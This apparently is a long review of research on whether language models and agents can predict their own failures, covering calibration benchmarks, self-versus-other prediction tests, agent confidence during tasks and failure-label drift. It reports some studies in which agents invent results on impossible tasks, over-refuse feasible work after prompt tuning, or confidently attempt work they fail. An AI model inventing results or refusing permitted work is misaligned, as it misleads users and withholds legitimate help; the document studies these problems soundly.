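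Wang's measure makes overconfidence look larger. It takes the gap between confidence and accuracy on each combined task and subtracts the gap for a single subject, which gives results between 0.434 and 0.758. If each combined task counts as either right or wrong, a model that correctly gave every task a 50% chance of success would still have a gap of 0.5 on each one. Comparing average confidence with average accuracy gives better evidence of overconfidence here.

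The last experiment tested whether models act on information about their weaknesses. Each of 597 tasks had two parts from different subjects, and the model could do a part itself or hand it over. Wang counted a failure as confident when the model attempted a part in one of its weak subjects and got it wrong. Showing models their own scores from the first experiment did not significantly reduce these failures. When an outside program used the scores to restrict what the models could do, the rate of confident failures fell 76%, from 0.600 to 0.143. Elsewhere the paper gives a reduction of 62%, from about 562 to 214 failures per 1,000 tasks.

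Wang concludes that outside control is a better route to safety than improved self-knowledge. But parts that the model hands over never count as failures, so a program that stopped a model from answering anything in its weak subjects would reduce the failure rate to zero. It would also block many correct answers, which this measure doesn't count. The experiment better supports a narrower conclusion, that telling a model where it is weak doesn't make it hand over the right work.

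*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether confidence is the best self-rating to ask a model for. Twelve models completed 38 tasks in eight domains, including coding, mathematics and understanding people. After each answer, the model rated six things from 1 to 10: the effort the task took, its understanding, its ability, how pleasant the task was, its self-esteem and the task's relevance to its goals. It rated its confidence last, so that it would not influence the other ratings.

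Ratings of low effort and high ability usually predicted success better than ratings of high confidence. On the harder tasks, the best rating for each model beat confidence by 6.7 percentage points of AUROC for proprietary models and 8.9 for open ones. These gains are somewhat inflated, because the best of seven noisy ratings will usually score higher than any particular one, even if all seven are equally good.

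Combining all the ratings avoids this problem. Decision trees trained on them improved AUROC on the harder tasks by 0.11 for proprietary models and 0.17 for open ones, compared with a regression on confidence alone. A plain average of the ratings did worse than confidence, so the clinic would need labelled failures to learn how much weight to give each rating. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also found that effort was most useful on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence were better on recall tasks.

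RadLE 2.0, a radiology benchmark from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, scores both accuracy and confidence. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, 16 models and a panel of radiologists diagnosed 200 cases and rated their confidence from 0 to 4. A correct answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at identifying cases to hand over.

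Several models would have scored much higher if they had answered "I don't know" more often. Open models and models trained specifically for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. This is good evidence that they failed to detect many of their mistakes.

The score itself is harder to interpret, because it mixes accuracy with self-knowledge. The maximum is 10 points per case, so a fully confident answer with probability p of being right is worth on average

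10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

This is positive whenever p is above 0.5. A model that answered every case with full confidence and got 70% right would score 1,400 − 600 = 800, more than Claude Fable 5, without flagging any of its mistakes. The rule is also more lenient than the clinic's threshold of 0.95.

### How to test for privileged access

None of these benchmarks can show where a model's estimate comes from. A high effort rating, for example, may only reflect how hard the question looks, which another model could also estimate. Bhattacharyya and colleagues leave open whether the ratings in their study reflect privileged access.

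*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains privileged access with the example of hunger. You have direct access to your hunger, while others must infer it from your expression, what you say or physiological measurements. An accurate self-report does not prove a model has this kind of access. Comsa and Shanahan reported that a language model could identify its sampling temperature, the setting that controls randomness, after writing a sentence. But Song and colleagues found that the model's report followed the style of the sentence, and that a different model could infer the temperature from the same text.

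The equivalent test for failure prediction uses two models, A and B. Both learn from the same records of A's successes and failures, then predict whether A will answer new questions correctly. If A has useful private information, its predictions should be more accurate than B's.

A could also win because it is better at this kind of prediction in general. To check this, both models should also learn to predict B. Let A→B be the AUROC of model A when it predicts B's success. Suppose A→A is 0.80 and B→A is 0.74. If A→B is 0.79 and B→B is 0.73, A is six points better at predicting either model, so there is no sign of private information. If A→B is instead 0.73 and B→B is 0.79, each model is better at predicting itself. Averaging the two differences cancels out A's or B's general skill as a predictor:

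self-advantage = ½[(A→A − B→A) + (B→B − A→B)]

This gives 0 in the first case and 0.06 in the second.

### Can models predict themselves better than each other?

Xiao and colleagues ran this test on MMLU with several pairs of models. In one version, the predictor received only the question, as for P(IK). In the other, it also received the target model's answer. The table gives their AUROCs and the self-advantage calculated from them.

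| Models A and B | Predictor sees | A→A | B→A | A→B | B→B | Self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | Question | 0.763 | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.747 | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | Question | 0.730 | 0.737 | 0.703 | 0.728 | +0.009 |
| Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | Question | 0.756 | 0.714 | 0.751 | 0.719 | +0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | Question and answer | 0.838 | 0.784 | 0.875 | 0.788 | −0.017 |
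| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | Question and answer | 0.791 | 0.790 | 0.804 | 0.775 | −0.014 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. With only the question, the self-advantage is positive for all three pairs but never much above 0.01. The tests had about 3,500 questions, which gives each AUROC a standard error of roughly 0.01. An advantage this small could therefore be due to chance.

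The AUROCs are stronger evidence than the accuracy figures in the paper's introduction, where Llama3-70B correctly predicts whether it will succeed on 77.6% of questions and Qwen2.5-72B correctly predicts whether Llama will succeed on 78.2%. Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would do at least as well as either model. Two predictors that barely use the question would also have accuracies close to each other.

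When the predictors could see the answer, the self-advantage was negative. Qwen2.5-72B was much better than Llama3-70B at telling Llama's correct answers from its incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.875 against 0.788. A likely reason is that the two models have different knowledge. If Llama learned a wrong fact in training, it may use that fact both to answer the question and to judge the answer. Xiao and colleagues attribute Qwen's result to its greater knowledge of the exam subjects.

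Training might have hidden some private information, so Xiao and colleagues also compared five models without training them for the task. On average, the models had an AUROC of 0.685 when predicting their own success and 0.694 when predicting each other's. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five. It predicted Mistral-7B's success with an AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.633 for Mistral-7B itself.

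Training on other models' records also helped. Xiao and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B only on its own record and another on the records of eight models, including Qwen3-8B. The second copy predicted Qwen3-8B's success better, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835. It had eight times as many examples, but most were about other models and would have helped little if Qwen3-8B's failures were very different from theirs.

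The predictor trained on eight models also worked for one it had never seen. It predicted the success of Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini with an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-Mini's own record and 0.643 for Phi-3-Mini's own P(True). In another test, removing the target model's name, so that the predictor saw only the question and the letter the model had chosen, lowered AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. Most of what the predictor had learned therefore applied to models in general.

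However, the test could miss private information if the two models fail on the same questions. Suppose A and B have the same outcome on 90% of questions. If each has access to its own uncertainty, B can usually predict A correctly from B's own uncertainty. Any advantage A has in predicting itself could then come only from the other 10% of questions. The results are strong evidence that the clinic can use another model as a predictor, but weaker evidence that models have no access to their own uncertainty. A sharper test would use only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

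### Can models predict their own behavior?

Researchers have also used this comparison to test whether models can predict their own behavior on questions that may have no right answer. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to predict what they would do in hypothetical situations. On simple tasks, a model was better at predicting its own behavior than a second model trained on the same examples of that behavior. Binder and colleagues took this as evidence of introspection but did not find the same advantage on more complex tasks.

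Later results are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how they would behave if a prompt were different, and trained each on the same kind of data about the other. The outside model did as well as the model predicting itself, so the study found no evidence of privileged access. It also reports that, in experiments with hints in the prompt, Binder and colleagues found no privileged access, while Li and colleagues (2026) found it.

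*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways. When the models saw only an abstract description of the test, their predictions correlated with the measured rates at 0.04. The correlation rose to 0.19 when they could see a record of their past behavior, but an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same record. The models also did no better with their own records than with another model's, so they may have used the records mainly to learn how language models tend to behave. The comparison with Claude has the problem described above, since Claude may just be the better forecaster.

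*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. It tested whether a model's explanation of its answer helps other models predict its behavior. The study replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The original explanations led to better predictions in every model family, even when the replacements came from stronger models, so a stronger model's general skill can't explain the result. But explanations may help predict what a model will do without revealing whether its answer is correct. For example, a model could accurately describe a faulty rule and apply it again on the next question.

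### Can GPT-OSS-120B recognize problems it will fail?

Yang and colleagues found a much larger gap than Xiao and colleagues did. They asked GPT-OSS-120B how likely it was to solve competition mathematics problems in one attempt, then asked two other models to predict whether it would succeed. None of the three had been trained to make such predictions. Each problem had one of ten difficulty levels, which served as a simple baseline.

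| Model predicting GPT-OSS-120B | Problems | AUROC | AUROC of difficulty level alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 329 | 0.859 | 0.773 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 423 | 0.768 | 0.756 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 423 | 0.743 | 0.756 |

The outside models predicted GPT-OSS-120B's success about as well as the difficulty level did, while GPT-OSS-120B itself did clearly better. Its estimates were also fairly well calibrated. It solved 97% of the problems it gave itself at least an 80% chance of solving, and 14% of those it gave itself less than a 20% chance of solving. Yang and colleagues treat this as evidence that a model's assessment of itself contains information that other models' estimates lack.

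GPT-OSS-120B gave no usable estimate for 94 of the 423 problems, so the models were not compared on exactly the same problems. The published rates imply that it solved about 70% of the missing problems and 52% of the others. But the difficulty level had similar AUROCs on the two sets, 0.773 and 0.756, so the missing problems probably explain little of the roughly 0.09 gap between GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma.

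A bigger problem is that Yang and colleagues did not test how well GPT-OSS-120B predicted the other models' success. It might have predicted them just as well, as Qwen3-8B did in Xiao and colleagues' comparison. Yang and colleagues tested how well Gemma predicted itself, but on a different set of 833 problems. Its AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.765 for the difficulty level. Gemma beat this baseline by 0.022 when predicting itself and by 0.012 when predicting GPT-OSS-120B, so it showed little sign of being better at predicting itself.

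GPT-OSS-120B may also have begun to solve some problems before giving its estimates. In 72 of the 94 cases where the estimate was missing, it had reached the token limit. Barkan and colleagues turned off hidden reasoning in their programming tests to prevent models from working on the problem before estimating. An estimate based on a partial attempt is still useful if it uses fewer tokens than a full answer, and Yang and colleagues' estimates averaged only about 340 tokens. But such an estimate would not show that the model can recognize its limits from the question alone.

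The estimates were useful for deciding when to use more tokens on a problem. Yang and colleagues kept the first answer if the model had given itself at least a 70% chance of success, and otherwise had it check and correct its work. This solved 78.0% of the problems, almost the same as correcting every answer (78.5%), and used 45,000 tokens per problem instead of 47,600. Token use fell only slightly because the model's estimate was below 70%, or missing, on most problems.

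### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

Yax and colleagues studied what models learn from being trained to predict their own success. They gave ten open models multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers measured accuracy on each question as the probability a model gave to the correct option. Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with this accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training data.

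Yax and colleagues also compared the trained confidence with the model's consistency, which measures how much its answers concentrate on one option:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here H is the entropy of the model's answer probabilities and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability, and 1 if it gives all its probability to one option. Suppose the model gives 0.97 to option B and 0.01 to each of the other three. Its consistency is 0.88 whether B is right or wrong, but its accuracy is 0.97 if B is right and 0.01 if another option is right.

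On unfamiliar medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). The model gave high confidence on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing among four options, although its accuracy on many questions was lower.

On arithmetic, by contrast, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test questions were much closer to the training questions than the medical ones were. When Yax and colleagues gave science and medical questions to the models trained on arithmetic, confidence again followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across individual questions, too, confidence came closer to consistency the further a question was from the training data.

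A predictor that tracks consistency can still be useful, because accurate models usually give their most consistent answers when they are right, and this signal carried over to new subjects. But the clinic could measure consistency without training a predictor, from the answer probabilities or by asking the same question several times. Outside the subjects in its training data, a trained self-predictor may therefore do little more than estimate, with less compute, how much repeated samples agree. Like repeated sampling, it would miss mistakes the model makes confidently.

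Yax and colleagues compare the two signals to first-person and third-person knowledge. They think a model gets the consistency signal from its own internal state, but learns its accuracy on a topic from its record, as an outside observer could. The second claim fits the results of Xiao and colleagues, in which outside models learned just as well from the records. The first claim suggests a limited kind of self-knowledge, since a model's uncertainty about its answer is a fact about the model. However, Yax and colleagues did not train a different model to predict the same consistency. If a different model could predict it equally well from the question alone, consistency would not require privileged access either.

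### Models trust an answer more when it is presented as their own

A model's after-the-fact confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) showed six open models MMLU questions with proposed answers and measured their confidence in three ways. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, in otherwise similar prompts.

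Every method gave higher average confidence for answers presented as the model's own. The difference was 15.8 percentage points for P(True), 18.1 points when the model gave a percentage and 26.8 points when it chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". The difference varied greatly between models, from 1.5 points for the percentages given by Llama 3.1 70B to 46.1 points for the phrases chosen by Qwen3-30B.

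The researchers tested all four options for every question, so most of the answers presented as the model's own were not ones it would have chosen. The extra confidence therefore came from how the answer was presented. If models used private knowledge of how they had reached an answer, a false label shouldn't have this effect. The result shows that a model's confidence can rise for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is right, though it doesn't rule out that models have such private knowledge.

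Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking for its confidence. This reduced average calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the method. But three quarters of the answers in the test were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. For a model that gets 80% of its answers right, the benefit could be smaller, and the change might even make it underconfident. The clinic should also check whether the new wording improves AUROC as well as calibration.

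A model's confidence may also have little to do with its reasoning. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested two models that can read images, hiding increasing amounts of their written reasoning before asking how confident they were. Their confidence fell only modestly as more of the reasoning was hidden, and rose again when all of it was hidden. If the models had been checking their reasoning for errors, their confidence should have depended much more on whether they had any to check.

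## Can an agent foresee failure in a task of many steps?

Suppose the clinic asks a language model to update a patient's medication list. The model has to open old records, query the pharmacy, check for interactions and enter the changes. A system that chooses each action after seeing the results of earlier ones is called an agent. A failure predictor for an agent estimates the probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything that has happened so far, and it can revise that estimate after every step.

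Small risks add up over many steps. If each of 20 steps succeeds 98% of the time and the agent can't repair any mistake, it will complete only 67% of its tasks. But agents often repair mistakes, and several actions may be right at the same step. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, therefore labels every step with the result of the finished task instead of judging each step separately.

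The outcome also depends on the agent's budget and tools. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested agents on command-line tasks such as configuring a system or repairing a code repository. Tmax-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, solved 55% of the tasks in one benchmark with a single attempt, and 84% at least once in 32 attempts. A forecast is therefore of little use unless it states the agent's budget, including the number of attempts. A failed attempt can also do more harm than a wrong exam answer, because the agent may leave the patient's list half changed.

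Long tasks make some predictors impractical. Taking ten samples at each of 70 steps, for example, requires 700 model calls. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) argues that asking the agent for its confidence is the most practical method, because sampling requires so many calls and most commercial interfaces don't provide token probabilities.

### Forecasts before the task begins

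Barkan and colleagues started with single-step tasks, the 1,140 Python problems. Every model overestimated its success on them, even though the researchers asked only for a percentage and warned that failing a problem after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. More capable models were not generally better at predicting their own success. Only the Claude models became less overconfident and achieved higher AUROC as their capability increased, and most of them still ranked the problems less well than several Llama and GPT models.

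The researchers had to switch off hidden reasoning so that no model could solve a problem before estimating its chances. The results therefore describe models that can't deliberate about their estimates or work through the problems they attempt, whereas the clinic would normally leave reasoning on. A model might forecast better if it first thought about what makes a problem hard, but this experiment can't show whether it would.

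### Nine work contracts

Barkan and colleagues then tested whether models learn from failure and act sensibly on their forecasts. They offered each model nine programming contracts in sequence. For each one, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. A correct solution earned a dollar, an incorrect one cost a dollar, and declining earned nothing. Earlier contracts, decisions and results stayed in the prompt, and reasoning was again turned off.

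The researchers drew the solvable contracts from 271 Python problems that every model had solved, and the unsolvable ones from 193 that every model had failed. For two models released later, they replaced the problems that didn't fit this pattern. Each trial had nine contracts, which can be solvable or unsolvable in 2⁹ = 512 different orders. The researchers used each order once, so exactly 256 of the 512 contracts at every position were solvable.

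Let a be the share of solvable contracts that a model accepts and b the share of unsolvable ones. Its expected profit per contract, in dollars, is

½ × a × 1 + ½ × b × (−1) = (a − b)/2

| Policy | Solvable contracts accepted | Unsolvable contracts accepted | Expected profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 100% | $0 |
| Decline everything | 0% | 0% | $0 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | $0 |
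| Perfect foresight | 100% | 0% | $0.50 |
| AUROC of 0.7, best threshold | 64% | 36% | $0.14 |

An agent with perfect foresight earns $4.50 on average over nine contracts. The last row is a rough calculation that assumes the estimates for solvable and unsolvable contracts follow two bell curves of equal width.

A model that accepts every contract earns nothing, however well its estimates rank them, so it must decline some to profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to do this, accepting about half of the offers by the fifth contract, and its profit rose even though its AUROC did not. GPT-4.1's estimates and acceptance rate hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract. But every model's average estimate stayed above 50%.

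A model that maximizes expected profit should accept a contract when p − (1 − p) is positive, or p is above 0.5. The models consistently used a higher threshold, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. An agent with a threshold of 0.8 treats losing a dollar as four times as important as gaining one. The prompt could also explain the higher threshold, because it included instructions to decline any contract the models weren't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. A model that had learned its estimates were too high would also be right to raise its threshold.

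The choice of problems limits what the profits show about self-knowledge. All the models had the same result on each problem, so a model could do well just by judging how hard the problem looked. Leaving out problems that only some models could solve probably made the ranking easier too.

### Does confidence become more accurate during a task?

For their longest tasks, Barkan and colleagues used 499 software-repair problems from SWE-bench Verified. Ten models estimated their chance of success after every tool call, up to a limit of 70 calls, and once more after submitting their work. A model can't solve these problems in hidden reasoning alone, so the researchers could leave reasoning on for four models. Those four forecast their success no better than the others.

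All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident during the task, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, although the researchers had expected forecasts to improve as a model learned more about the problem. Some of the benchmark's tests reject correct code, which would make models look more overconfident than they are, but this can't explain why the estimates rose during the task. Only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, ranked tasks significantly better with their final estimate than with their estimate after the first tool call.

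The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence first increased quickly on the tasks they would eventually solve, which improved the ranking, and then increased slowly on the tasks they would fail, which undid the improvement. For these models, the clinic would get the best warning early in the task.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied 100 harder software tasks from SWE-bench Pro. They paused each run at three points and had a separate copy of the same model review the work so far. They found that confidence fell during the tasks.

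| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run | AUROC at the same points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success moved closer to its true success rate and then fell below it, while its AUROC dropped almost to chance. Its confidence fell about as much on successful runs as on failed ones. A clinic that stopped every run when confidence fell would therefore stop many that were going well.

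The two studies may have found opposite trends because they differed in who made the estimate. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the agent judged its own work. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, a reviewer read another agent's work and was instructed to look for signs of confusion. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models trust an answer more when it is presented as their own, which fits this explanation. But the two agent studies also used different models and tasks, which could account for the opposite trends.

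Seeing the finished work did not help the reviewers much either. Before the task, copies of GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 that could only read the code had AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.64. Copies that reviewed the completed repair had AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.55. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the additional evidence improved the forecasts. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible repair distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the problem.

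### Small and large models on terminal tasks

Suvarna and colleagues compared two small models with GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with publicly available weights. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone. The table covers TBLite, with 100 tasks, and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 89. Each average prediction is the model's success rate on a single attempt plus the published gap between the two.

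| Model | TBLite: solved | TBLite: predicted | Gap in points | Terminal-Bench 2.1: solved | Terminal-Bench 2.1: predicted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 13 | 62% | 77% | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 22 | 32% | 56% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 38 | 22% | 63% | 41 |

On TBLite, the three models predicted similar success rates, so the small models were more overconfident mainly because they solved fewer tasks. On one task from Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both gave themselves an 88% chance of success, but Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 attempts and GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26.

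GLM-5.2's Brier score on TBLite was 0.21, compared with about 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. None of the three did better than a constant prediction of its own success rate, which would have scored about 0.20 for GLM-5.2 and 0.25 for each small model. The models' estimates may still rank tasks usefully, but neither the gaps nor the Brier scores measure ranking separately. The comparison is also weak evidence about the best agents, since the leading system on Terminal-Bench 2.1 solved 87% of the tasks.

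### Stated confidence in searches through documents

More recent frontier models also give high confidence to many wrong answers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested six models on 41 financial questions that require an agent to combine facts from several documents. Each model answered every question three times with only the relevant documents available and three times with those documents among many irrelevant ones, and gave its confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer.

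With the irrelevant documents present, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 118 of its 123 answers a confidence of at least 90. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98, but only 81% of them were correct. Claude Fable 5 gave 81 answers a confidence of at least 90, with an average of 94, and 89% of them were correct. Across the six models, 72% of wrong answers had a confidence of 80 or more.

That share is uncertain because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers for their wording, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". A provisional regrading lowered the share to about 50%, which still leaves many confident mistakes. The test is also small, and Sánchez alone reviewed the sample of answers used to check the grading.

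Sánchez's results suggest a simple way to predict failure without using stated confidence. In 25 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 123 runs among irrelevant documents, the agent used up its search budget and had to answer with what it had found. It got 44% of those answers right, compared with 88% of the others. Predicting failure only from whether the agent ran out of budget gives an AUROC of 0.71. Using the paper's confidence bands for the same answers gives 0.57, although this ignores differences within each band. The clinic should therefore record whether an agent ran out of budget, whatever confidence it states.

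### Recognizing that a task is impossible

An agent may also fail because nobody could complete the task as stated. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) altered ordinary tasks to make them impossible or ambiguous. One task required the agent to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 such terminal tasks, but it also stopped in the required way, gave the right reason and avoided inventing a result in only 26. An accurate forecast is therefore not enough if the agent carries on anyway. Similarly, Wang found in MIRROR that telling models about their weak subjects did not significantly reduce their confident failures.

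Chen and colleagues then searched for better instructions and control programs without changing the model. In simulated retail service, the best version raised the share of impossible tasks handled correctly from 42% to 61% on the tasks used in the search. On new tasks, that share stayed at 25%, and success on feasible tasks fell from 59% to 28%. When the search also rewarded completing feasible tasks, the selected version still completed 59% of new feasible tasks. Rewarding only refusals can therefore make an agent less useful without making it better at recognizing unfamiliar obstacles.

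If the problem is a vague request, the agent can ask the user instead of stopping. Matsnev had agents give one number for their confidence in their next action and another for how much of the request was unclear. When the second number was high, the agent asked the user a question. On household tasks, some with deliberately vague requests, this improved the F1 score for asking at the right time by an average of 73% across five models, compared with a method that used a single confidence number.

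### Can training or rescaling improve an agent's confidence?

Rescaling can correct an agent's average confidence without making it better at ranking tasks. Kaddour and colleagues report that fitting a logistic curve to GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates from reviews of its finished work reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. Such a curve preserves the order of the estimates, so their AUROC stays at 0.58. With ranking this weak, most rescaled estimates will lie near the overall success rate of 35%, so they will give the clinic little help in choosing between tasks.

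Asking the reviewer to look for bugs may help more. For Claude Opus 4.5, this lowered calibration error from 0.37 to 0.24 and raised AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64, though with so few tasks the rise in AUROC is only weak evidence of an effect on ranking. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered confidence about equally on good and bad repairs, so only calibration improved.

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, built an assessor that uses the record of a finished run to predict whether the agent succeeded. It applies logistic regression to 48 numbers that describe how the agent's token probabilities vary within and between steps, how the run begins and ends, and how long it is. The table compares the assessor with stated confidence and with the rescaled average token probability in the last step. Each cell gives calibration error, then AUROC.

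| Questions | Stated confidence | Last-step probability, rescaled | Assessor using the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.121, 0.655 | 0.071, 0.698 | 0.068, 0.752 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.454, 0.593 | 0.139, 0.610 | 0.102, 0.706 |
| Very hard expert questions (HLE) | 0.656, 0.614 | 0.436, 0.628 | 0.031, 0.644 |

The assessor improved both measures, but its AUROC was only 0.02 to 0.06 above the best simple signal on each benchmark. On HLE, calibration error fell sharply while ranking barely changed. The rescaling method may explain much of this difference. Temperature scaling, in its usual form for a single probability, can't move an estimate across 0.5. If an agent fails nearly every question and all its estimates start above 0.5, this method can't make them low enough. Logistic regression can, because it also fits a constant. Comparing the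 assessor with a baseline that fits a constant would be a fairer test of how much the 48 numbers contribute to calibration.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that tools for gathering evidence make agents overconfident because they return noisy information, while tools that check work and give definite feedback keep confidence closer to accuracy. Its training method rewards confidence separately on right and wrong answers. The main reported benefit is lower calibration error, with competitive task performance.

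Hathidara trained agents to forecast the outcome of the whole task. Each step's reward includes 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. This term is highest on average when c equals the true probability of success. On simulated household tasks, four versions of the method lowered the calibration error of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 and raised its AUROC over the first three steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

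Most of the improvement in calibration came from learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell with training from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Always predicting a 5.7% chance of success would give a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

The number of steps taken can also make an agent's confidence look more informative than it is. If successful attempts always ended after 10 steps and failed ones continued for 50, scoring each step only by how early it comes would give an AUROC of 0.90, because every step after the tenth would belong to a failure. When Hathidara trained agents on recorded runs in three environments, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output had AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. The trained confidence had AUROCs of 0.68, 0.72 and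 0.85, so it did better only in the third environment. Barkan and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing different tasks at the same step.

Hathidara also compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. On the household tasks, training did not measurably improve the agent's ability to tell these apart, so the overall gain came from recognizing earlier which tasks it would probably fail. On a set of text games, training did improve this ability, but only in the early steps. The clinic could use such an agent's confidence to decide at the start which tasks to give to a person, but would have much less reason to trust it when deciding whether to abandon one attempt and try again.

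## Why do failure labels go out of date when the model changes?

Suppose the clinic has recorded which of 500 exam questions its language model gets wrong, and the supplier then releases a new version. The answer key is still good, because the right drug dose doesn't depend on which model answers. But the failure labels record how the old version's answers compared with the key, so they may be wrong for the new version, and the clinic has to run the questions again. Changing the prompt, the sampling settings or the number of attempts, or adding a tool, can also change the labels, even if the trained model stays the same.

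The clinic can't tell from accuracy alone how many labels have changed. Suppose accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, so the number of failures falls from 150 to 100. The new version may have fixed 50 old failures and made no new mistakes, which changes 50 labels. Or it may have fixed all 150 and failed on 100 questions that the old version got right, which changes 250. If it fixed 75 old failures and made 25 new mistakes, half of the old failure labels are now wrong, and a quarter of the new version's failures are on questions labelled as successes.

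### Methods that create their own test sets

Failure labels can also change within a single experiment. Some of the confidence methods that Jaeger and colleagues tested change how the classifier is trained, for instance by adding dropout or changing the penalty for mistakes, so it gets different images wrong. The researchers point out that each such method in effect creates its own test set, with the same images but different failure labels. Fine-tuning a language model to state its confidence can also change the failure labels if it changes the model's answers.

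The table shows how this can change AUROC, using the earlier example of ten exam questions with scores from 0.95 down to 0.20. Only the system's mistakes differ between rows.

| Version of the system | Questions it gets wrong | Accuracy | AUROC | Area under risk-coverage curve (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3rd, 7th, 10th | 70% | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Two extra mistakes | 3rd, 7th, 8th, 9th, 10th | 50% | 0.88 | 0.26 |
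| Same number of mistakes, one on a different question | 7th, 9th, 10th | 70% | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The version with two extra mistakes is worse than the original, but AUROC rises from 0.67 to 0.88 because the extra mistakes are on questions with low scores.

Metrics based on precision have a similar problem. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) notes that the area under the precision-recall curve can increase because a method detects errors better or because the classifier makes more of them. Flagging inputs at random gives a precision of 3% for a classifier that fails 3% of the time and 30% for one that fails 30% of the time. According to Jaeger and colleagues, this area is typically highest at the start of training, when the classifier makes the most errors.

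*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) concluded that AUROCs for detecting mistakes cannot be compared directly between models, because each model's mistakes define a different classification problem. This is right when the aim is to find the better confidence method. But a buyer choosing between two finished products can still compare how well each one's confidence scores separate its mistakes from its correct answers, as long as the buyer also compares accuracy.

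### Scoring the system and the predictor together

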